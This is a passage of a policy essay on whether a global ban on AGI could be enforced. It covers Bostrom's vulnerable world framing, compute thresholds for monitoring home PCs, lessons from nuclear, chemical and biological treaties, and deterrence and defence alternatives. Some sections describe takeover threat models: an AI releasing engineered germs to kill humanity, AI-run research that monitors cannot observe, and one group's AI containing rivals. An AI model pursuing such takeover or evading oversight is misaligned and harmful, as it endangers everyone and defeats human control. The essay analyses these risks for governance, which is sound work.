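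Bostrom writes that much stronger policing and global governance would be necessary to stabilize civilization "in a range of scenarios". He says this is a reason to favour them, and that its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also lists drawbacks, including support for despotic regimes and pressure on people to hide unusual opinions. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance", although readers often take the Panopticon as a recommendation. He also describes partial measures for particular technologies, such as background checks on laboratory staff, or having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people would not need machines of their own.

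### Which type of vulnerability is AGI?

If only states and large companies can build AGI, it fits Type 2a best. Bostrom makes this connection in a note about a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. The danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors, so monitoring private citizens does little to reduce it. Bostrom finds it less clear how domestic surveillance could help in Type 2a. He thinks it might make arms agreements easier to verify but could equally make conflicts between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with strong control over their own people. At this stage, a ban on AGI needs the inspections of chips and laboratories described in earlier sections, and governments or a dominant enforcer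 willing to act on the results.

If a home computer is enough to build AGI, the danger is closer to Bostrom's Type 1, and his argument for watching everyone applies. The fit is imperfect because Type 1 depends on people who want destruction or do not mind causing it. Someone could build a misaligned AGI out of curiosity, for money, or because they believed it was safe. These are the ordinary motives of Type 2b, but one such AGI could be enough to cause the disaster.

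A ban on AGI is harder to enforce when many people could build it. Bostrom notes that when many people can each act alone, the chance that somebody does so approaches certainty as their number grows. He and two co-authors call one form of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". People may share the same goals but judge the danger differently, and the one who judges it least serious decides for everyone. Suppose 1,000 teams could build AGI, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of deciding the ban is mistaken and going ahead. The chance that none does so in a given year is about 37%. With 10,000 teams, it is less than 0.01%.

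Ordinary motives also make AGI easier to police. Bostrom's case against relying on punishment assumes that some people cannot be deterred, but a hobbyist or an ambitious engineer usually can be. Heavy penalties and occasional checks might stop most potential violators, though probably not those who think they are saving the world by building a safe AGI before somebody else builds a dangerous one.

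### Where the turning point lies

A ban would need much less monitoring if building AGI requires scarce hardware than if common hardware is enough. The most advanced AI chips are expensive and come from a few factories, while the world already has more than a billion home computers.

The table shows what a violator would need to finish a training run in one year of continuous computing. It assumes, as in earlier sections, that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and costs about $31,000, and that a home PC has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity.

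| Training run (FLOP) | H100s for one year | Cost of the H100s | Home PCs for one year | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3,200 | $100 million | 10,000–32,000 | States and large companies |
| 10^25 | 320 | $10 million | 1,000–3,200 | Medium-sized companies |
| 10^24 | 32 | $1 million | 100–320 | Small companies, university laboratories |
| 10^23 | 3 | $100,000 | 10–32 | A few people with savings |
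| 10^22 | A third of one | – | 1–3 | A hobbyist |
| 10^21 | A thirtieth of one | – | 1, for 5 weeks to 4 months | Almost anyone with a PC |

The numbers are based on perfect efficiency, so a real violator would need more hardware or more time. Home PCs would also lose much of their speed if they had to exchange data over ordinary internet connections.

Bostrom compares two weapons that five semi-skilled people could each make in a year. He thinks civilization might survive if the weapon is a single small nuclear bomb, because most cities would escape, but would probably collapse within a few years if it is a germ that kills billions after one release. The more damage one success can do, the harder the weapon can be to make and still count as Type 1. If one AGI could kill everyone, as proponents of a ban believe, AGI would become a Type 1 danger once a small team could build it.

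In the table, this happens at about 10^23 FLOP, when five people could buy the chips for $20,000 each. It might happen earlier, because the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep without monitoring could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. At this stage, inspectors could still avoid watching everyone by lowering the 16-chip limit, recording sales of server chips and watching the buyers. Bostrom recommends this sort of targeted measure for biology.

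Targeted monitoring would fail once developing AGI took only about 10^22 FLOP, because one to three home PCs would be enough and buying them would no longer be suspicious. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the requirement would fall from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP in about two years, so a regime might have little time between needing to track small teams and needing to monitor every household. If research ran at a tenth of its former pace, the same fall would take about 21 years.

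Better home computers could also bring the turning point closer. The table describes today's PCs, and each tenfold improvement would raise the dangerous level by one row. MIRI's draft would restrict the design of better AI chips, but gaming chips do similar calculations. Scher and Thiergart list the difficulty of defining an AI chip among the factors that determine which hardware to monitor.

The leak of a finished model could also make surveillance of everyone necessary, because a violator would only have to run it. Memory would be the main obstacle. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, while the largest gaming cards hold about 32. A violator would need about 16 such cards, or would have to run the model very slowly on ordinary memory. If developers compressed the model to fit on one card, a leak would let people run a dangerous AGI at home,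 without a large training run that inspectors could detect.

### Could anyone monitor home computers?

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for a halt restricts research partly to keep the world from reaching the point where consumer computers would have to be monitored. They say it is unclear whether anyone could do this and that it is "certainly not morally desirable". They offer no plan for continuing the halt if the research ban fails, but say world leaders might one day have to weigh the risk from a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how much gaming chips and ordinary processors matter to a halt, and how AI could be shut down if consumer hardware were enough for dangerous work.

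Visits by inspectors would not be enough. An inspector who checked ten home computers a day for 200 days a year would check 2,000, so checking a billion once a year would take 500,000 inspectors. Even then, if a training run took five weeks, a violator could start after one visit and finish long before the next.

Bostrom says that whether surveillance could stop a Type 1 attack depends on how long the attack takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them from innocent behaviour. Training an AI at home would probably take weeks or months, which would give the police time. But the preparations are almost invisible, because a PC training a model looks much like one running a game and uses about as much electricity as a small heater.

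Freedom tags would help with part of this. Bostrom points out that they would film everything people typed and had on their screens, so the authorities would not need to break encryption. But cameras are better suited to catching people who assemble bombs, because an AI project takes place mostly inside the machine. To enforce a ban on AGI, the system would have to recognise a new training method in the code people wrote. A violator could also start a program that somebody else had written and leave it running for months with the screen off. If an AI system wrote the program, there might be no human activity to film.

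Monitoring software on every computer would suit the problem better because it could report long periods of heavy calculation to inspectors without sending them video of people's homes. In principle, it could inspect private files only when the pattern of calculation looked like training. However, people could remove the software or disconnect the machine, so manufacturers would have to build the monitoring into the hardware, and officials would have to replace or confiscate a billion older computers. This would still put monitoring in every home, even if it collected less information than the Panopticon.

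A regime could also reduce the number of powerful machines. People could keep simple computers and send demanding work to monitored data centers, much as Bostrom has suggested replacing private DNA synthesis machines with a service. Officials would then look for forbidden hardware rather than forbidden behaviour. Gamers, film editors and scientists would lose their own powerful machines, and their work would pass through computers the regime could inspect. This would fail if AGI could run on the simple computers too.

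Timing makes all of these options harder. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be only hours or days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping most of it switched off, although he accepts that this would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A regime that bans AGI would face a worse version of this problem, because nobody knows how much computing AGI requires. Its leaders could not tell which row of the table applied, so they would have to decide whether to monitor every household without knowing whether the danger was already present, decades away or imaginary.

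### Critics and possible replies

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the hypothesis in 2018, after Bostrom released an early version of the paper. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, as many people in technology believe. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality. Heavier weapons were far more lethal, but they needed large support teams, and nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar.

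Bostrom could reply that his hypothesis does not require a trend, because in "easy nukes" a single discovery creates the danger and the data look reassuring until then. He also does not claim that the world is already vulnerable. But Hanson's objection still weakens the case for acting now, since without past evidence the probability of a black ball is guesswork. The amount of computing needed for a given AI ability is falling, but that trend measures what AI systems can do, not how many people they kill. A commenter on Hanson's post also pointed out that the cost of building a weapon matters less if others can steal it. The cost of training an AI model likewise matters less if others can steal its weights.

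Hanson also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against those that governance could cause, and that researchers should look for unfamiliar examples of both. Bostrom says openly that he mainly discusses one side. That answers the charge of bias, but his paper therefore can't be used to judge whether the benefits of universal surveillance would outweigh its drawbacks.

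Some critics in online forums doubt that enough people want mass destruction to justify watching everyone. They argue that terrorists usually have goals, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them, and that groups seeking to end the world for its own sake are small and probably not very competent. Such groups would also need the right knowledge and equipment. The critics add that terrible attacks already seem possible in theory but rarely happen, which suggests that they are harder than they look, that attackers are less capable, or that existing defences work better than people think.

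Bostrom would answer that Type 1 describes a future in which the knowledge and equipment are easy to get. He cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in his view, would probably have used them. The critics' point has some force for AGI as long as building it takes rare skills. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding one among 50,000 experts, while a billion computer owners would include about 1,000. But the argument about motives is weaker for AGI than for germs or bombs, because someone could build a dangerous AGI without wanting to harm anyone.

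In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a commentary for the journal that published Bostrom's paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković presents his two proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework. He objects to treating invention as a random draw, because engineers develop technologies in steps that depend on earlier ones. He argues that researchers could therefore map the possibilities in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to most drivers but is routine for a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together.

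Ćirković concedes that the mapping could count as the risk assessment that Bostrom already recommends. Bostrom would probably add that an assessment reduces risk only if it leads to some other measure, and that a map of dangerous technologies could help people who wanted to use them. The map would also add little to the case for banning AGI, because the ban's proponents already believe that AGI is the black ball. They do not know whether it could be built cheaply, and they want to forbid the research that could find a way to do so.

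Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism produces many of the people in the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, universal surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. On Bostrom's assumptions, doubling the number of such people would raise the risk by only 5–10%, and a system that caught nearly everyone could cope with the increase. The effect would be more serious if the system missed a fixed share of violators, because twice as many would escape. Resentment of surveillance might also make people who had only doubted the danger of AGI willing to break the ban.

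Other critics think that better defences could replace surveillance. Cheap vaccines and protective equipment might make an engineered germ survivable. A defender of Bostrom replied in a forum discussion that a technology counts as a black ball only if it devastates civilization by default, so the scenario already assumes that such defences fail. The critic answered that the need for surveillance then follows from the definition, not from evidence. The exchange leaves open whether AGI is such a technology. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes good enough and affordable. If the first group's AI could reliably contain weaker newcomers after a pivotal act, the regime could leave home computers unmonitored even after they became powerful enough to train an AGI.

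## What do the nuclear, chemical and biological bans show?

Governments have tried to control whole classes of weapons by inspection since the 1940s, and their record shows how long such controls last and how they fail. Most of the evidence comes from treaties that countries joined voluntarily, so it is more relevant to a negotiated halt than to a pivotal act. The closest parallel to a ban imposed on an unwilling country is the inspection of Iraq after its defeat in 1991.

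### Why the planners of 1946 rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection could not provide security if countries ran their own nuclear plants and merely promised not to make bombs.

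Peaceful and military work are much the same up to a late stage, so inspectors would have to judge what an operator intended. The report included an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, a type of uranium enrichment plant, against theft or diversion would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such a dreary job, and expected questioning by privileged foreigners to cause friction everywhere, including in the United States. They also thought a country that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong motive to cheat.

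Another objection was that inspectors who did no research would fall behind and could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. This problem is worse for a ban on AGI. An inspectorate that did no AI research might not recognise a new training method that needs few chips, but one that did such research would be advancing the technology it was supposed to stop.

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control all uranium and thorium mining, run the plants that make bomb material, and do all research into atomic explosives. Countries could carry on safer work, such as medical research and small reactors, under licence. Any mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no government could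 gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

MIRI's draft follows part of this logic, because an unregistered cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents breaks the rules whatever it is computing. But the draft leaves large data centers with their owners, and inspectors have to work out whether the chips are training a forbidden model. Barnard and colleagues would probably have objected to this, since it depends on monitoring permitted work under national control.

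The Acheson-Lilienthal report's 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy was feasible only because bombs needed uranium. According to the report, protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI chips are comparable to uranium as long as AGI needs thousands of them, but a ban would be much harder to monitor if AGI could be developed on home computers.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report was wrong about some of the physics. It assumed that the Authority could "denature" bomb material, making it useless for weapons without a major technical effort, but this proved impossible. It also said that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The plan might still have worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off. Still, some of the best-informed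 people in the world wrote the report, and one of the technical boundaries they set lasted six years.

### The veto and the failure of the plan

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. In the speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

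Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. This would have disarmed the United States, the only country with the bomb, before there was much of a control system. Baruch would not compromise either, and in October he said the United States would sign no atomic agreement that included the veto, according to *United States’ Stand*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

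Zaidi and Dafoe argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the veto was strategically irrelevant, as critics of Baruch had already said in 1946. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. The American and Chinese vetoes over challenge inspections in MIRI's draft matter more, because they can be used before the other side knows whether there has been a violation, although a refusal would itself be a warning.

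In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended it in practice. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset larger Soviet forces and expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits before the United States gave up its weapons. More fundamentally, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing too much from the outcome, since this is a single case and historians know much less about the Soviet side.

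A pivotal act would remove the need for rivals to agree, but not the conflict between transparency and security. People under inspection would still have reason to hide things from inspectors who could pass what they saw to a hostile power.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses the system that Barnard and colleagues had rejected, in which countries run their own nuclear plants and inspectors audit the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. In recent years the IAEA has had a regular safeguards budget of roughly €150 million a year and a little under 300 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The 1946 estimate was that a single enrichment plant would need at least that many inspectors.

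The IAEA manages with so few people because it mostly counts material. Inspectors check records, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. For highly enriched uranium, the key quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out a bomb. Inspectors monitoring AI development would have no equivalent material to count, because chips do not use up or produce a substance that they could weigh afterwards.

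**Iraq.** For decades the IAEA mainly checked what countries had declared. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. The work expanded after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and stayed largely hidden for about a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War, the victors made Iraq accept inspectors with much wider powers, who uncovered and dismantled the programme.

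In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and search for traces of enriched uranium in dust and soil. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but each country decides for itself whether to accept it.

Iraq also shows the opposite error. Inspectors left in 1998, and when they returned in late 2002 they found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 anyway, claiming that Iraq still had such weapons. Their own searchers later found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. After a pivotal act, the group enforcing the ban could make the same mistake.

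**North Korea.** Inspectors arrived in North Korea in 1992 and soon found that their samples did not match the country's account of its plutonium. A 1994 deal froze its known reactor for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years of warning. They tried talks and sanctions, but did not risk a war that could have destroyed much of Seoul. Barnard and colleagues had wanted danger signals early enough for other countries to act, but early warning helps only if those countries are willing to act.

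The 2015 nuclear deal barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67%, compared with about 90% for a typical bomb, and capped its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kg. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

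When Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that this was enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. That agrees with the stockpile's uranium-235 content of about 265 kg, or 10.6 of the agency's 25-kg units. Uranium at 60% has already been through about 99% of the separation work needed to reach 90%, so the remaining breakout time was very short.

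The United States joined the attack in June 2025, and both countries struck nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. Before the first strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not locate the 60% uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, Weiss (2026) reported in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. Its inspectors had entered the Bushehr power plant in September, but not the bombed sites. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

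None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that the agency had seen no repairs at the damaged sites. The strikes may well have delayed the programme, but they also ended the monitoring that let other countries know where the material was. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and says it will not readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war is permanently over and Iran's conditions are met.

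This is the closest real example of someone destroying a rival's machines without setting up a standing regime afterward. An enforcer strong enough to compel access, as the victors did in Iraq in 1991, might avoid the same result. If it could not compel access, each attack would give the survivors another reason to hide.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors watched as governments destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also make around 240 visits to industrial plants in a normal year.

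The convention has been much less effective against weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and the government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 sites might be linked to the chemical weapons programme. Syria had declared only about two dozen, and had kept up the deception for 11 years despite many visits by inspectors.

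Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and Western countries imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested one of the challenge inspections that Scher cites as a precedent. Governments may fear that a fruitless inspection would clear a guilty country, reveal what their spies knew, or provoke a similar request. MIRI's draft also relies on challenge inspections, but the convention's record suggests governments might not request them even with good grounds. They would presumably be less hesitant if they thought a hidden data center could kill everyone.

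### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly expanded its own weapons programme in the 1970s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as civilian. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

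In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but nobody had the right to inspect the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave the first detailed account by a senior insider. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after it had violated the ban for 17 years. Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits stopped after a few years.

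The case also tests the hope that whistleblowers will expose large secret projects. The earlier illustration assumed that each member of a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. If the Soviet programme had 30,000 staff, that rate would have produced 300 reports a year. Instead, the first senior insider came forward after 14 years, or 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 staff would have its first such defector after about 2,100 years on average. The calculation is crude, because many employees knew only their own part of the work, the Soviet Union punished defectors' families, and less senior people had passed on hints. A company in a democracy would leak far sooner, but the 1% rate is probably much too optimistic for a closed state.

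Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and biodefence research. The Soviet Union had raised a similar objection to nuclear inspections in 1946, and a government could raise it against almost any plan to inspect AI laboratories.

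### How AI compares

The table rates AI on the assumption that AGI still takes a large amount of computing.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Large: mines, reactors, enrichment plants | Medium: factories that look like ordinary ones | Small: laboratories and fermenters | Large for big data centers, tiny for research |
| Who could break the ban | A few dozen states | Most states and some groups | Most states and some groups | Some states and companies now, more as algorithms improve |
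| Legitimate uses | Electricity, medicine | Most of the chemical industry | Medicine, farming, research | Potentially most of the economy |
| Breakout time | Weeks to years | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Hours to years, depending on chips |
| Is one missed violation fatal? | Not so far | No | Not so far | Yes, if the ban's supporters are right |

Large-scale AI training resembles nuclear weapons development in its physical footprint, while AI research is closer to biological weapons development. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a 2025 paper on AI and international law, describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that uses specific materials found in only some parts of the world. Chips are similarly specific and scarce, but AI methods are changing much faster than methods for building nuclear bombs. The biological record is a warning about what might happen if AI development no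 longer needed scarce chips.

AI is harder to control than nuclear technology was in 1946 because it has more actors and more legitimate uses. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments ran nuclear research in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI and would probably keep advancing it whatever governments did. Nuclear power had no proven economic value when Baruch spoke, so countries would have given up only a hoped-for benefit. A ban on AGI would require them to give up improvements to a technology that they already use and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to build. The chemical convention shows that inspections can coexist with a large civilian industry, but chemical companies lose almost nothing by not making nerve gas.

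Breakout time is the least favourable comparison for relying on diplomacy. North Korea took almost four years from leaving the treaty to testing a bomb, and Baruch worried about a 12-month breakout. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A stock of permitted chips therefore resembles Iran's 60% uranium, because most of the work of breaking out is already done. Letting countries keep chips for ordinary uses, as MIRI's draft would, is like letting every country keep such a stockpile under guard.

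### Whether a ban could survive a failure

Weapons bans have lasted despite violations because the world could survive the violations. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, four more countries have built nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and South Africa did so outside the treaty, and North Korea did so after using the treaty to obtain nuclear technology. The world learned for certain only in 1993 that South Africa had built six bombs, which it had already dismantled. Most people still count the treaty as a success, since in the 1960s many expected far more countries to have the bomb by now.

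A ban on AGI with the same record would have failed four times in 56 years, or about once every 14 years. If failures came at random at that rate, a ban would have about a 12% chance of lasting 30 years without one and a 3% chance of lasting 50. Counting only North Korea, the one country that broke out from inside the treaty, raises those chances to 59% and 41%.

These figures are only rough guides, because they rest on just four cases and the treaty's members never treated a new nuclear power as a threat to everyone's survival. They tolerated India and Pakistan partly because deterrence seemed likely to contain them. Governments convinced that one AGI could kill everyone would spend more on inspection and use force sooner, and might enforce a ban much better. But everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the dangers of AI are harder to see, so a government might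 break the ban because it did not believe in them, and threats of retaliation work poorly on a government that expects to win.

Some writers conclude from the failure of 1946 that the world should aim lower. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement, such as the weaker IAEA, may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. That is a fair reading of nuclear history, in which partial measures delayed the spread of the bomb by decades. Similar measures would be worth having for AI if the aim is delay, as in a conditional halt. For a permanent ban, they would be enough only if a late AGI project could be contained after it succeeded, as deterrence has so far contained North Korea. An enforcer with a much stronger AI might manage that, but no nuclear, chemical or biological ban has had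 an enforcer of that kind.

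## Could rival AGI be stopped without worldwide monitoring?

According to the upkeep argument, a ban requires worldwide detection. Other methods might need less detection because they work by deterring rival projects, surviving them, overpowering them or taking away their equipment. Another proposal would share enforcement among many institutions. All of these still involve some monitoring, but the amount varies greatly.

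### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the threat of sabotage to keep any state from seeking dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made the attempt, its rivals would disable the project, perhaps by a covert cyberattack and in the extreme by bombing its data centers. A laboratory preparing a pivotal act would be an obvious target, since a plan to shut down every rival is a bid for dominance.

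In the best case, deterrence would not need inspectors in universities or homes. A few powerful states would watch one another's largest projects, as their intelligence agencies presumably do already. But deterrence also relies on inspections, transparency about data centers and the tracking of AI chips, so it has much in common with MIRI's plan for a negotiated halt.

A simple calculation shows how good the watching has to be. Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses L if rivals disable it, and let p be the chance that rivals both notice the project and disable it in time. The attempt is worth

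(1 − p) × G − p × L,

which is negative only if p is greater than G / (G + L). If the prize is worth ten times the loss, p has to exceed 91%. Rivals with a 95% chance of noticing the project and a 95% chance of disabling it would reach only 90%. They could make up for poor detection by threatening something worse than the loss of some data centers. If the loss were as great as the prize, p would need to exceed only 50%, but a threat that severe might mean war, and the other side might not believe it.

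Critics have concentrated on these weaknesses. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the red lines for AI development are unclear and cannot be monitored, and that sabotage may not stop a rival's progress. Red lines would be hard to monitor if AI systems did the research, for example, because a data center full of automated researchers might look much like one that serves ordinary customers.

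In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics and repeat the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, states will spy on and threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone designs a scheme, and the practical question is how to make that situation stable.

Even a stable version of MAIM would not last as long as a permanent ban. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to persist for decades, and it might not, because training could become harder to detect. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes about 116 days, which gives spies time to find it and governments time to react. If better algorithms cut the required compute a hundredfold, the same cluster would finish in 28 hours, or 1,000 chips could do the work in 116 days at a site that satellites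 might miss. Deterrence also works poorly on people who think they will not be found.

After a pivotal act, a dominant enforcer could make far more credible threats than one superpower can make against another. Fewer people would then try to break the ban, but the enforcer would still need to find those who did.

### Defences good enough to survive a hostile AI

Another approach is to let rivals build what they like and make the world hard to destroy. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that if defensive AI can shift the balance toward defense in the areas that matter, the world may depend less on difficult global measures such as pauses.

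In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which the leading AI releases a dozen slow-acting germs in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

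Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop even measles, but that is true only near the top of the range. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut brings that number to 1 or below, while a 10-fold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease still spreads. Buterin thinks much larger reductions are possible, but an engineered germ could also be worse than measles.

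He is similarly hopeful about computer security. An attacker who alone had a superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws at first, but once such tools are widely available, developers can find the flaws before releasing their software. People would have their own loyal AI systems to help them resist manipulation. He concedes that his biological measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), though he thinks neither could bring the sudden victory in the scenario.

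The disagreement depends partly on whether an attacker has to succeed once or everywhere. According to the essay on the offence-defence balance, attackers have often had the advantage because they need only one weak point, while a defender must secure many. If a defender has 2,000 weak points and secures each with 99.9% reliability, the chance that all of them hold is only about 14%. But an AI that wants to eliminate humanity in a single attack has to overcome every independent group of defenders. If there are 50 such groups and the attack has a 90% chance against each, the chance that it defeats all of them is about 0.5%. Buterin uses this point to argue that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already has a strong position and something to lose.

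The 0.5% holds only if the defences are independent. Buterin names three preconditions for his approach. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. The first two might not hold if most governments bought their defences from the same supplier.

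Scher and colleagues, who want a negotiated halt, expect defence to lag behind attack for a time even where it eventually wins. Superintelligence might also make new kinds of attack possible, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They give no calculation, and Buterin calls his own arguments speculative, so the question remains open. But the two positions carry different risks, because a society that wrongly relies on defence may have no opportunity to try anything else.

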